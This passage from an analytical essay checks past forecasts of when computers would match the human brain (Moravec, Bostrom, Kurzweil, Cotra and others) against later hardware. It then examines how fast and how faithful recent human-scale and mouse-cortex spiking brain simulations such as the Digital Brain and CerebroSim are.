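| Pearson, 2005 | An uploaded mind | Supercomputer | 2050 for the rich, 2075–2080 for others | Not due |
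| Izhikevich, late 2000s | Spiking model of 10^11 neurons in real time | Almost a million processors | By 2016 | Missed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 (spiking network) | $1 million machine | 2019 or 2042 | First date missed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^22 to 10^27 (ion channels to protein complexes) | $1 million machine | 2033–2052 or 2068–2100 | Not due |
| Cotra, 2020 | Enough computing to train transformative AI | Largest training run | Median about 2050 | She moved it to 2040 in 2022 |

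Forecasts of the fastest supercomputer were the most accurate. Most forecasts of cheap machines predicted them too early, and forecasts of what people would do with the machines were even less accurate. Cotra, however, expected advanced AI too late. Bell noticed a similar split in his own forecasts, which had usually been too cautious about hardware and too hopeful about software. In 1960 he guessed that useful progress on speech recognition would take 20 years, and it took almost twice as long.

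### Moravec's receding date

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to give a computer stereo vision, and the mainframe he used was far too slow even for that. He compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that the brain does about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, so colleagues found Moravec's estimate very pessimistic.

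Moravec had also noticed that the cost of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade. He reasoned that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could link a million single-chip computers in about ten years for a few billion dollars. His 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, therefore suggested that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

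By the end of the 1970s he had concluded that nobody would pay for such a project. He then guessed that a budget like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories would produce a fast enough supercomputer in about 20 years. He was right about the arithmetic speed, since the fastest machine of December 1997 ran at 1.5×10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he switched to the retina method and scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 operations per second for the brain. He also switched to a $10,000 computer, which put the date at 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, got 10^14, and asked when a $1,000 computer would reach that speed. His 1998 paper gives the 2020s, while his 2004 account gives about 2030.

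Moravec's date therefore moved about 40 years later, though he had hardly changed his mind about the trend. His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, and the budget he assumed fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of about three million. Together those changes require 28 more doublings of computing power per dollar. At his original rate of a hundredfold per decade, these take 42 years, which moves a date of 1988 to 2030.

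Moravec used chess to check his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power. The IBM computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS of chess calculation, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he gave no independent evidence for that efficiency, which is the value needed to make the two figures agree.

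Moravec's forecast for the 2020s has held up fairly well. In 1997 a personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it needed 20 doublings to reach his figure of 100 million MIPS. That takes until 2017 at one doubling a year, or 2027 at one every 18 months. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999 without the rest of the computer, runs at about 5.6×10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, a little over half of Moravec's figure. It is several times faster on low-precision matrix arithmetic.

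Moravec's forecast for memory has failed. He assigned one byte to each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes for the brain. He expected computers fast enough to match the brain to have that much memory, because computers had always had about one byte for each instruction per second. Bostrom made the same assumption and concluded that forecasters could concentrate on speed. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Nvidia's Rubin racks have one byte for every 3,800 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Since the 1990s, memory capacity has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed, and a brain model needs a great deal of both.

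### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his lower figure. For the upper figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. A rate of 100 signals per second is far higher than the brain's energy supply allows, but he presented the result as close to a maximum. With speeds doubling every 12 or 18 months, the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

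Both forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10^17 in 2018. The fastest supercomputer's speed doubled about every 1.3 years from 1997 to 2020, within the range Bostrom assumed. He also considered only machines that were sure to be built, because governments wanted them for weapons research and other science.

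IBM's plan proved less reliable than Bostrom's trend. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom reported that IBM expected to have a machine faster than 10^15 operations per second by about 2005. The first such machine, IBM's Roadrunner, arrived in 2008.

Bostrom also needed a forecast for software, so he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's architecture and learning rules well enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012. They still don't agree on how the brain learns. AI researchers built powerful systems anyway, by training artificial networks with methods that Bostrom considered biologically unrealistic. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

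### Why Bell and Gray chose 2047

Bell and Gray took their brain estimate from Peter Cochrane, a researcher at British Telecom, who in 1996 put the brain at 10^15 operations per second with 10 terabytes of memory. They wrote that computers could have these capabilities by 2047 if trends continued. Their chapter does not use the number of synapses or the firing rate.

The Roadrunner supercomputer ran at 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, 39 years before 2047, and Nvidia's H100, a single data-center chip, reached that speed with 16-bit numbers in 2022. But Bell and Gray were describing a computer that a person would wear, an assistant able to recall everything its owner had read, heard and seen, so they could still be right. The AI circuits in high-end phones now do tens of trillions of low-precision operations per second, which is 10 to 100 times slower than 10^15.

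Bell and Gray chose 2047 because it is the centenary of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society founded in 1947. Their chapter appeared in a book about the next fifty years of computing, published for the society's fiftieth anniversary. They calculated that computers would be 10 billion times faster by 2047 if progress stayed at 60 percent a year. Their cautious estimate was 100,000 times, which assumed a 450-fold gain in transistors per chip by 2010, taken from an industry roadmap, and growth of only 16 percent a year after that.

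A personal computer with 100 MIPS would therefore reach 10^13 operations per second by 2047 in the cautious version and 10^18 if the trend continued. Cochrane's figure lies between these two. If speed grew 60 percent a year, the computer would reach 10^15 in about 2031, so Bell and Gray gave 2047 as a year by which this could happen, not as their estimate of when it would.

They did predict when computers would reach one specific speed, the speed needed to draw the film *Toy Story* as fast as people watch it. The 165-MIPS workstations used for the film had needed seven hours per frame, so drawing 24 frames a second required 605,000 times the speed, or about 10^14 operations per second. They expected a machine of the same price to reach that speed by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with a list price of $1,999, reached it with 32-bit numbers in 2025.

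### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain and Pearson's PlayStation

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gives two figures for the computing power needed to match the brain. He estimated that the brain has 10^16 synaptic events per second and that reproducing each one takes about 1,000 calculations, so an emulation would need 10^19 calculations per second. He thought 10^16 was enough for a machine that performed the functions of every brain region without reproducing each synaptic event. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach the lower figure by about 2020 and uploading to be possible by the end of the 2030s. He set the Singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all people combined, in 2045.

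Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, judged the hardware prediction correct because the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had reached 488 petaflops by 2021. That is about 50 times Kurzweil's lower requirement of 10^16 FLOP/s, but a twentieth of his figure for emulation. Fugaku cost about a billion dollars. Supercomputers had already passed the lower requirement in 2011, with the K computer.

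Kurzweil was far too optimistic about when a $1,000 computer would reach 10^16 FLOP/s. An RTX 5080 alone uses up the $1,000 and is about 180 times too slow with 32-bit numbers. At a Rubin rack's price per operation, $1,000 buys 3.7×10^13 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is eight doublings short. At Epoch AI's measured rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2041, two decades later than he projected.

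Pearson based his much-quoted forecast partly on game consoles. AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) gives his estimate that Sony's newly announced PlayStation 3 was 1 percent as powerful as a human brain and 35 times as powerful as the PlayStation 2. According to BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005), he expected the PlayStation 5 to match the brain and thought a conscious computer could exist by 2020.

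Pearson put the PlayStation 3 at 1 percent of a human brain's computing power, so the PlayStation 5 would match a brain if each new console were ten times as fast as the last. That must have seemed a modest assumption after a 35-fold jump. Sony advertised the PlayStation 3 at about 2 teraflops, which would put a brain at about 200 teraflops. The PlayStation 5 came out in 2020 with about 10 teraflops, a twentieth of that. Much of Sony's 2005 figure came from graphics circuits that could do only fixed tasks. Counting only the programmable circuits, the PlayStation 3 had perhaps 0.4 teraflops. That would put a brain at about 40 teraflops, and the PlayStation 5 reached about a quarter of that. No computer was widely accepted as conscious in 2020 either.

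ArtsJournal's *Upload Your Brain To A Supercomputer?* quotes Pearson as saying that uploading would be feasible for the rich by 2050 and routine by 2075 or 2080. In these interviews he did not give a FLOP/s requirement or explain how anyone would scan the brain. His main argument was that "45 years is a hell of a long time in IT".

The delay before everyone else could afford uploading is arithmetically plausible. If prices halve every 2.5 years, an upload that costs $10 million in 2050 would cost about $10,000 in 2075 and $2,400 in 2080. If prices halve every 1.7 years, it would cost about $10,000 by 2067. This 17-year delay is closer to the shorter one in AFP's report, in which only the rich could afford uploading for "a decade or two".

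### Izhikevich's brain in real time

Izhikevich based his date on a simulation he had run. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes his website as saying that in October 2005 he finished simulating one second of activity in a network of 10^11 spiking neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. The simulation took 50 days on 27 processors, which is about 4.3 million times slower than a brain. Even with perfect scaling, running it in real time would have required 117 million of the same processors.

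He later told an audience at Texas Christian University that he and his colleagues might be able to run a human-sized model in real time by 2016 on just under a million processors, according to TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*. Each processor would have to be about 120 times faster than in 2005, which is about seven doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, the popular form of Moore's law, that takes a little over ten years from October 2005 and ends in early 2016. This matches his date, though the lecture report doesn't include his reasoning.

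The million processors arrived early, in IBM's Sequoia supercomputer, which had about 1.6 million cores in 2012. But the cores were not 120 times faster, because clock speeds had barely risen since his run. The projected seven doublings of speed per processor had been a reasonable extrapolation from the 1990s, when clock speeds were still rising quickly.

Nobody met the 2016 date. In 2023, *Digital Twin Brain* still described simulations of nearly the whole human brain with realistic structure as typically slower than real time. The largest machines now have enough memory, at least for the cortex. Future Timeline (2026) reports a method that could let JUPITER, Europe's first exaflop supercomputer, hold a spiking model of 20 billion neurons and about 10^14 synapses, roughly the size of a human cortex.

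### The 2008 roadmap at 2026 prices

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each level of detail, both for a machine costing $1 million. The later dates come from extrapolating the speed per dollar of ordinary computers, which grew tenfold every 6.4 years. The earlier dates use supercomputers and a tenfold gain every 3.7 years.

| Level of detail | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
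|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolites | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 2048 | 2093 |
| Protein complexes | 2052 | 2100 |

The earliest projected date was 2019, when $1 million was supposed to buy 10^18 FLOP/s. At the end of 2026, $1 million still doesn't buy that much, whatever kind of arithmetic the brain model uses.

| Hardware and arithmetic | What $1 million buys, FLOP/s | Times too slow |
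|---|---|---|
| Rubin rack, 8-bit, matrices | 1.6×10^17 | 6 |
| RTX 5080 cards alone, 32-bit, general | 5.6×10^16 | 18 |
| Rubin rack, 16-bit, matrices | 3.7×10^16 | 27 |
| Rubin rack, 32-bit, general | 1.2×10^15 | 830 |
| Rubin rack, 64-bit, general | 3.1×10^14 | 3,200 |

Adjusting for inflation closes little of the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom used 2007 dollars, and prices have risen by more than half since then, so an equivalent budget today would be around $1.6 million.

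Part of the error seems to come from the starting point. The supercomputer column begins with 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and a footnote cites Roadrunner. But Roadrunner cost about $100 million, as their appendix notes, so $1 million bought only about 10^13 FLOP/s. Every date in the column therefore fits a $100 million machine. Correcting this hundredfold error makes each date 7.4 years later, which moves the spiking network from 2019 to 2026 and electrophysiology from 2033 to 2041.

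Even the corrected date of 2026 was too early, because the growth rate was also wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom took the 3.7-year figure from the TOP500 ranking, which records speed but not price, and used it as the growth rate of speed per dollar. They noted that supercomputers were getting faster partly because each new one had more processors, but more processors also cost more.

The growth in speed then slowed too. If the fastest machine had kept getting ten times faster every 3.7 years after Roadrunner, the leader of the November 2026 list would run at nearly 100 exaflops, but China's LineShine runs at 2.2.

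Between Roadrunner and a Rubin rack, speed per dollar doubled every 3.8 years if both use 64-bit numbers. If the Rubin rack uses 16-bit numbers, the doubling time is 1.6 years, but some of that gain comes from less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips, 1.7 and 2.5 years, lie between the two. All of these doubling times are longer than 13 months. Over 18 years, doubling every 13 months multiplies speed per dollar by about 100,000, while doubling every 2.5 years multiplies it by about 150.

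The ordinary-computer trend has done much better. It implied that $1 million would buy about 3×10^15 FLOP/s at the end of 2026, which is roughly a tenth of what a Rubin rack gives with 16-bit numbers and ten times what it gives with 64-bit numbers. By the same trend, a spiking network becomes affordable in 2042, a few years later than the 2035 to 2039 that today's extrapolations give for 16-bit arithmetic at the measured rates. For electrophysiology, the trend gives 2068, which is between the dates of 2058 and 2072 that the measured rates give.

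Sandberg and Bostrom thought it possible to emulate a human at the level of electrophysiology before mid-century, but that now looks unlikely on a budget of $1 million. A project with $1 billion could still buy 10^22 FLOP/s by about 2041 at the faster measured rate or 2047 at the slower one, if it could also get the electricity. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to limit massively parallel machines after 2016 to between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s, but the dates in their table assume the trend continues well beyond that limit.

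### Cotra's forecast of transformative AI

Cotra's 2020 report, known as *Biological Anchors*, forecasts when developers will be able to train an AI capable enough to transform the economy by doing human work. It uses the brain to estimate how much computation the training would take, but does not estimate when anyone could copy a brain.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, describes Cotra's method. She made several guesses, which she called anchors, at the total number of operations needed for a whole training run, rather than the speed needed. One anchor covers all the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Others start from the speed of the human brain and vary how far ahead the AI must plan, from seconds to years. She weighted the anchors, projected how much computing developers could afford, and found the year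 when they could afford the required amount. Her median was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

Her anchors were a surprisingly small source of error. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing all of them except the one based on a human brain that plans over hours or days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low guesses cancel out. Her projections of spending and chip prices were also close to what happened.

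The mistake was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to train an equally good system with less computing. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computing by 2019, an improvement of about 70 percent a year. She suspected that progress on a less well-defined goal would be slower, so she assumed about 30 percent. In 2025 John Crox compared a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI and found that the rate was about 200 percent, or a tripling every year. The 2020 paper had measured progress on image classification, an old problem on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

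Crox multiplied algorithmic progress by growth in spending, chip price-performance and the length of training runs. The models had assumed that the product, called effective computing, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it must grow by about twelve factors of ten, which would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

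In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her January 14 forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later.

Moving the dates for emulation forward by the same amount would be a mistake, because an emulation's programmers can save computing only below the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for large savings of this kind, but none of the studies that Cotra or Crox used measured them, because all of those studies were about training AI systems.

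### Why so many dates fall near 2050

Five of these projections fall between 2044 and 2052, which can look like agreement among independent experts. The last column shows each one recalculated on a single trend, starting from the price of a Rubin rack at the end of 2026, with speed per dollar doubling every 1.7 years.

| Forecaster | Date | What happens then | Date on a single trend |
|---|---|---|---|
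| Kurzweil | 2045 | Machine intelligence far exceeds all human intelligence | No single requirement |
| Bell and Gray | 2047 | A wearable computer has 10^15 operations per second | 2035, if it costs $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2044, 2048, 2052 | $1 million buys 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP/s | 2075, 2080, 2086 |
| Pearson | 2050 | A rich person can upload | No stated requirement |
| Cotra | About 2050 | Even odds that transformative AI exists | Not a speed |

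The requirements that can be compared range from 10^15 to 10^27 FLOP/s, a factor of a trillion. Bell and Gray assumed a small requirement and a small device, and allowed plenty of time. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed huge requirements, a very fast trend, and a starting price that was a hundred times too low. These choices happened to offset each other. On the single trend, the dates are up to 51 years apart.

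The forecasters also had different goals. Only Pearson gave a date for uploading a person, and only he published no calculation for his date. Bell and Gray wanted an assistant with a perfect memory. Cotra's date was for an AI that might have nothing in common with a brain. Within two years of publishing it she moved it by ten years, and the revised date would not have qualified for this list.

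## What brain-sized simulations have shown so far

Two teams have run spiking models with about 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the Digital Brain, which a group at Fudan University in Shanghai runs on graphics chips. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on China's LineShine supercomputer that simulates twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. These runs show how much of a computer's listed speed a brain model can use, which forecasters previously had to guess.

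The usual measure of a simulation's speed is the real-time factor, the computer time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 1 means the model runs as fast as a brain, and a factor of 65 means one second of brain activity takes 65 seconds to compute.

Earlier teams worked up to this size on older machines. The Fudan group's 2023 paper, *Digital Twin Brain*, includes a 2012 run of IBM's Compass simulator in its survey. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki used Japan's K computer for *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019), and RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes a later run on its successor, Fugaku. The table also includes a simulated mouse cortex with far more detailed neurons.

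| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | IBM Blue Gene/Q | Simple spiking | 388 |
| Cortical sheet, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes of K | Leaky integrate-and-fire | About 350 |
| Cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Fugaku | Simple spiking | Not stated |
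| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Not stated |

Fourteen years ago, Compass simulated about three-quarters as many neurons as the human brain has. Since then, simulations have improved mostly in speed and number of synapses.

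### How a supercomputer runs a spiking network

A supercomputer consists of thousands of nodes, which are separate computers that exchange messages over a network. The program first divides the neurons among the nodes. It then repeats three steps for every slice of simulated time, usually 0.1 or 1 millisecond:

1. Each node updates the voltage of every neuron it holds and lists the neurons that fired.
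2. The node sends this list to the nodes that hold the neurons on the receiving end.
3. Each receiving node looks up the synapses that an arriving spike affects and adds their weights to the inputs of its own neurons.

Real spikes take time to travel along an axon, so the program has to store or calculate a delay for each connection. The delays also give messages between processors time to arrive. If the shortest delay in the network is 1 millisecond, Igarashi and his colleagues' program exchanges spikes every half millisecond. Spikes from the first half millisecond travel during the second, while the processors keep calculating, and take effect in the third.

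The Digital Brain uses the same idea within each node. A chip updates its neurons, passes the list of spikes to the node's main processor to send, and adds up the spikes from its own neurons while it waits for the rest. Fudan's software also places strongly connected neurons on the same chip where it can. According to Wang and Aimone, chips within a group send spikes to each other directly, while a bridge node forwards spikes between groups. This prevents thousands of nodes from all communicating with each other at once.

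### Why memory and communication run out before arithmetic

Updating the neurons is relatively easy, because simple models of all 86 billion need only about 10^15 operations per simulated second. Simulating the synapses is harder, mainly because the computer has to store them, find them and send spikes to them.

Memory limits the size of the model. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) put 2.5 billion synapses on a chip with 64 gigabytes of memory, or at most 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 40,000 chips. The Digital Brain had 224 terabytes of chip memory for 47.8 trillion synapses, or less than five bytes each. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes nearly five bytes, so a plain table of all the connections would have left no room for their weights. This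 is consistent with Golosio and colleagues' remark that the Digital Brain does not store individual synapses.

CerebroSim can also avoid storing each neuron's targets, weights and delays by recalculating them every time the neuron fires. This works because a random-number generator that starts from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same sequence. The method makes sense only because the machine has spare computing capacity. In a test on less than 1 percent of the model, it cut memory use to 22 percent of what a standard format needed.

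Memory is also too slow to keep the processors busy. A LineShine node can do 120.6 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, but its fastest memory delivers only about 8 trillion bytes per second. If delivering a spike to one synapse means reading 8 bytes and doing two operations, memory could supply enough data for 2 trillion operations per second, or 1.7 percent of the node's peak. Real programs can be slower than this because the synapses they need are scattered around memory, or faster because some data come from a processor's own small, fast stores.

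The measured speed is close to this. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 nodes, which is 1.1 percent of their combined peak of 2.22 exaflops (18,432 × 120.6 teraflops). LineShine's score on HPCG, the scattered-memory test, is nearly the same at about 22 petaflops, while its Linpack score is a hundred times higher. HPCG is therefore a much better guide than Linpack to how fast a machine can run a simple brain model.

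The Digital Brain's chips ran even further below their peak of 9 teraflops each. A chip ran at 54 gigaflops, or 0.6 percent of its peak, while updating voltages, and at only 2 to 3 gigaflops, or about 0.03 percent, while adding up incoming spikes.

Communication also wastes capacity. CerebroSim divides its neurons among nearly 300,000 processes, and each sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages that average 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only when messages are several thousand bytes long, and Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of CerebroSim's size would reach about 4.4 percent of that speed. They therefore combine messages going the same way and send some early when the biological delay allows it. This made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster than a version using standard communication routines, a large gain for software but a small one compared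 with the hundredfold gap between sustained and peak speed.

The gap between computing speed and the speed of memory and networks is wider in newer machines. Igarashi and colleagues reported that, from K to Fugaku, computing speed per node would rise about 20-fold, memory speed 10-fold and network speed only 2-fold. The figures for Fugaku that Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) give in *CORTEX* work out to three operations for every byte its memory can deliver. For LineShine the ratio is 15. A forecast based on the growth of FLOP/s will therefore give too early a date for this kind of model, unless designers change the balance.

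### How fast the human-sized models ran

The Digital Brain took 65 seconds to simulate one second with neurons firing 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. All three rates are well above what the brain's energy supply seems to allow, but a network with realistic rates would not run much faster. Extrapolating the measurements to zero spikes gives about 50 seconds, which suggests that most of the delay comes from work the machine does whether or not neurons fire.

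The chips spend some of the running time waiting for each other. All of them have to finish a time step before any can start the next, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. In a smaller network firing at 7.7 spikes per second, the slowest chip took 59 percent longer than the average. This is partly because the brain's wiring is uneven. When the Fudan group simulated an artificial brain in which each small region was connected to only two neighbors, the simulation ran much faster than a realistic one of the same size.

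At its best speed, the Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than a brain, an enormous improvement on Izhikevich's 2005 network of 10^11 neurons, which ran 4.3 million times slower. But that is still slow for many purposes. One simulated day would take more than two months, and an upload running at that pace could not hold a conversation with anyone outside the computer. Wang and Aimone point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks and months, so researchers would like simulations that run much faster than real time.

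CerebroSim's speed relative to real time is unknown because Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity their run covered. They report about 2,900 seconds of computing, which at 24.44 petaflops is roughly 7×10^19 operations. If the run covered 10 seconds of brain activity, it was about 290 times slower than real time and took 7×10^18 operations per simulated second. If it covered 100 seconds, both figures would be one-tenth as large. Going from 4,608 nodes, the fewest that could hold the whole model, to 18,432 gave 94 percent of the ideal fourfold speedup.

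### Measured against the estimate of 10^18

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating the human brain as a spiking network would take 10^18 FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes of memory. The LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim have a peak speed of 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s and about 10,600 terabytes of memory, most of it in slower chips. By these two numbers, the world's largest supercomputers reached hardware parity with the brain at this level of detail within 18 years of the roadmap. The $1 million machine that the roadmap also forecast is still years away.

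The estimate is less accurate about how much computation the simulation needs. The Digital Brain is the better test because its real-time factor is known. It took 65 seconds to simulate one second. Even if every kind of calculation had run at its measured speed for all of that time, each chip would have averaged at most 0.28 teraflops. All 14,012 chips together would then have done at most about 2.6×10^17 operations per simulated second, a quarter of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. The difference is partly because their calculation updates every synapse at every time step.

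But a computer whose peak speed only matched the number of operations needed per second would be far too slow. The Fudan cluster had a peak speed of 126 petaflops, so it could have done 8×10^18 operations in the 65 seconds it took to simulate one second of brain activity. If it kept the same efficiency as it grew, a real-time version would need a peak of 8×10^18 FLOP/s, eight times the roadmap's estimate. The model also had only about a twentieth of the 10^15 synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. The estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s is therefore probably higher than the number of operations a simulation needs per second, but lower than the peak speed a computer would need to run it in real time.

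Wang and Aimone were more optimistic. They noted that the Digital Brain represented roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses on roughly a tenth of an exascale machine, and inferred that today's largest computers are about big enough to model every synapse. That inference is reasonable for storing the model, and CerebroSim has since shown that a larger machine can hold more. But it doesn't show that such a machine could run the model in real time, because their comparison leaves out the 65-fold slowdown.

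Golosio and colleagues estimated that the supercomputer JUPITER could fit a cortex-sized network of 20 billion neurons, but Futurism wrongly reported that they had demonstrated one. Their largest actual simulation had about 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 chips of another supercomputer, Leonardo. To study bigger networks, they had four chips each build their share of the network as though thousands of other chips were present, then measured how much memory and time this took. This is a sensible way to check whether a model fits, but it sends no spikes, so it can't measure how fast the model would run.

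### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

The 2025 mouse cortex simulation tested biological detail rather than size. According to GeekWire (2025), it models each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments and took no more than 32 seconds on Fugaku to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the Allen Institute in Seattle who worked on the model, said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

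The mouse model's extra detail required far more hardware. Golosio and colleagues simulated parts of a macaque's visual cortex with 24 billion synapses, nearly as many as in the mouse model, but represented each of the 4 million neurons with a single voltage. That network ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics chips, while the mouse model ran 32 times slower than real time on 145,728 nodes.

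Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops for the mouse run, about 1.6 percent of those nodes' peak. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, so it required about 2.3×10^17 operations, or 2.6×10^10 per neuron. A human brain with 86 billion neurons modeled the same way would need about 2×10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. This is close to the 10^21 that the standard equations give for neurons with 10,000 compartments, even though the mouse neurons have only hundreds. A computer that also ran at 1.6 percent of its peak would need a peak speed of more than 10^23 FLOP/s, some 60,000 times LineShine's Linpack score.

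This calculation is rough because human neurons differ from mouse neurons, most of the human brain's neurons are tiny granule cells that need fewer compartments, and better software could raise the efficiency. On the other hand, the model is simplified. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulator's developers, describes its neurons as perisomatic, meaning that they have voltage-sensitive ion channels around the cell body and passive dendrites. The model therefore wouldn't reproduce the dendritic spikes that make real neurons hard to imitate.

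Arkhipov thinks Fugaku could also hold a detailed model of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the model would take about six hours to simulate one second. Researchers could use it to study brief events, such as the response to a flash of light, but it would be too slow for studying how animals learn.

The University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers led the work, announced a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" with 86 connected regions. Arkhipov was more cautious, telling GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate" and that making it realistic would take far more experimental data. The model has no plasticity, so it can't learn, and it also lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

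### Nobody's brain

The human-sized models copy the brain much less closely than the mouse model does. Feng and colleagues built CerebroSim's network by dividing the brain into 19,968 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that an MRI scanner distinguishes. They gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its gray matter. A voxel in the cortex has roughly 870,000 neurons, and one elsewhere has about 46 million. They used diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibers, to estimate how strongly each voxel connects to the others.

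Below that scale, the program drew individual connections at random according to the estimated probabilities, and drew their weights and delays from normal distributions. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with random background input standing in for whatever the model leaves out. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think biologists don't yet know enough to set the learning rules for a whole brain.

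Little of the model's wiring comes from measurement. The scan can supply at most about 400 million connection strengths between 19,968 voxels, but the model has 100 trillion synapses, or about 250,000 for each of those values. A different random seed would produce a different set of synapses that fits the scan equally well. The seed would matter if the network represented a particular person, because that person's memories depend on which synapses are strong and which are weak.

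CerebroSim's most effective way of saving memory is to regenerate its synapses from a short seed instead of storing them, which works only because they are random and fixed. An upload could not use this method. A living brain's synapses result from growth and decades of experience, and no short seed reproduces them. A computer would have to store each one, and keep storing the changes if the upload was to learn anything.

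The biological evidence for CerebroSim is also thin. Feng and colleagues plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons, from a network in a normal state and one with epilepsy, and describe the normal firing as steadier. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals in fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The run is an achievement in computing, but they report no test in which the network does anything a person does.

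The Fudan group tried such a test. They scanned a participant who looked at 18 pleasant pictures and rated each one from 0 to 10, then adjusted the Digital Brain until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed the real ones. The average correlation between the two across the cortex was 0.75. They then worked out a formula relating the participant's brain activity to the ratings and applied it to the model's activity. The predicted ratings correlated at 0.655 with the real ones.

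This result goes beyond what other human-sized simulations have shown, but it doesn't mean that the model had the participant's feelings about the pictures. The group fitted the model to scans from the same task, so much of the agreement comes from the fitting. They also discarded the first two pictures, which leaves 16 ratings from one participant. The fitting adjusted settings shared by whole populations of neurons, not single synapses. The group estimated those settings on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then drew the values for the full-sized one at random. An fMRI signal averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over seconds, so a vast number of networks could have produced the same signal.

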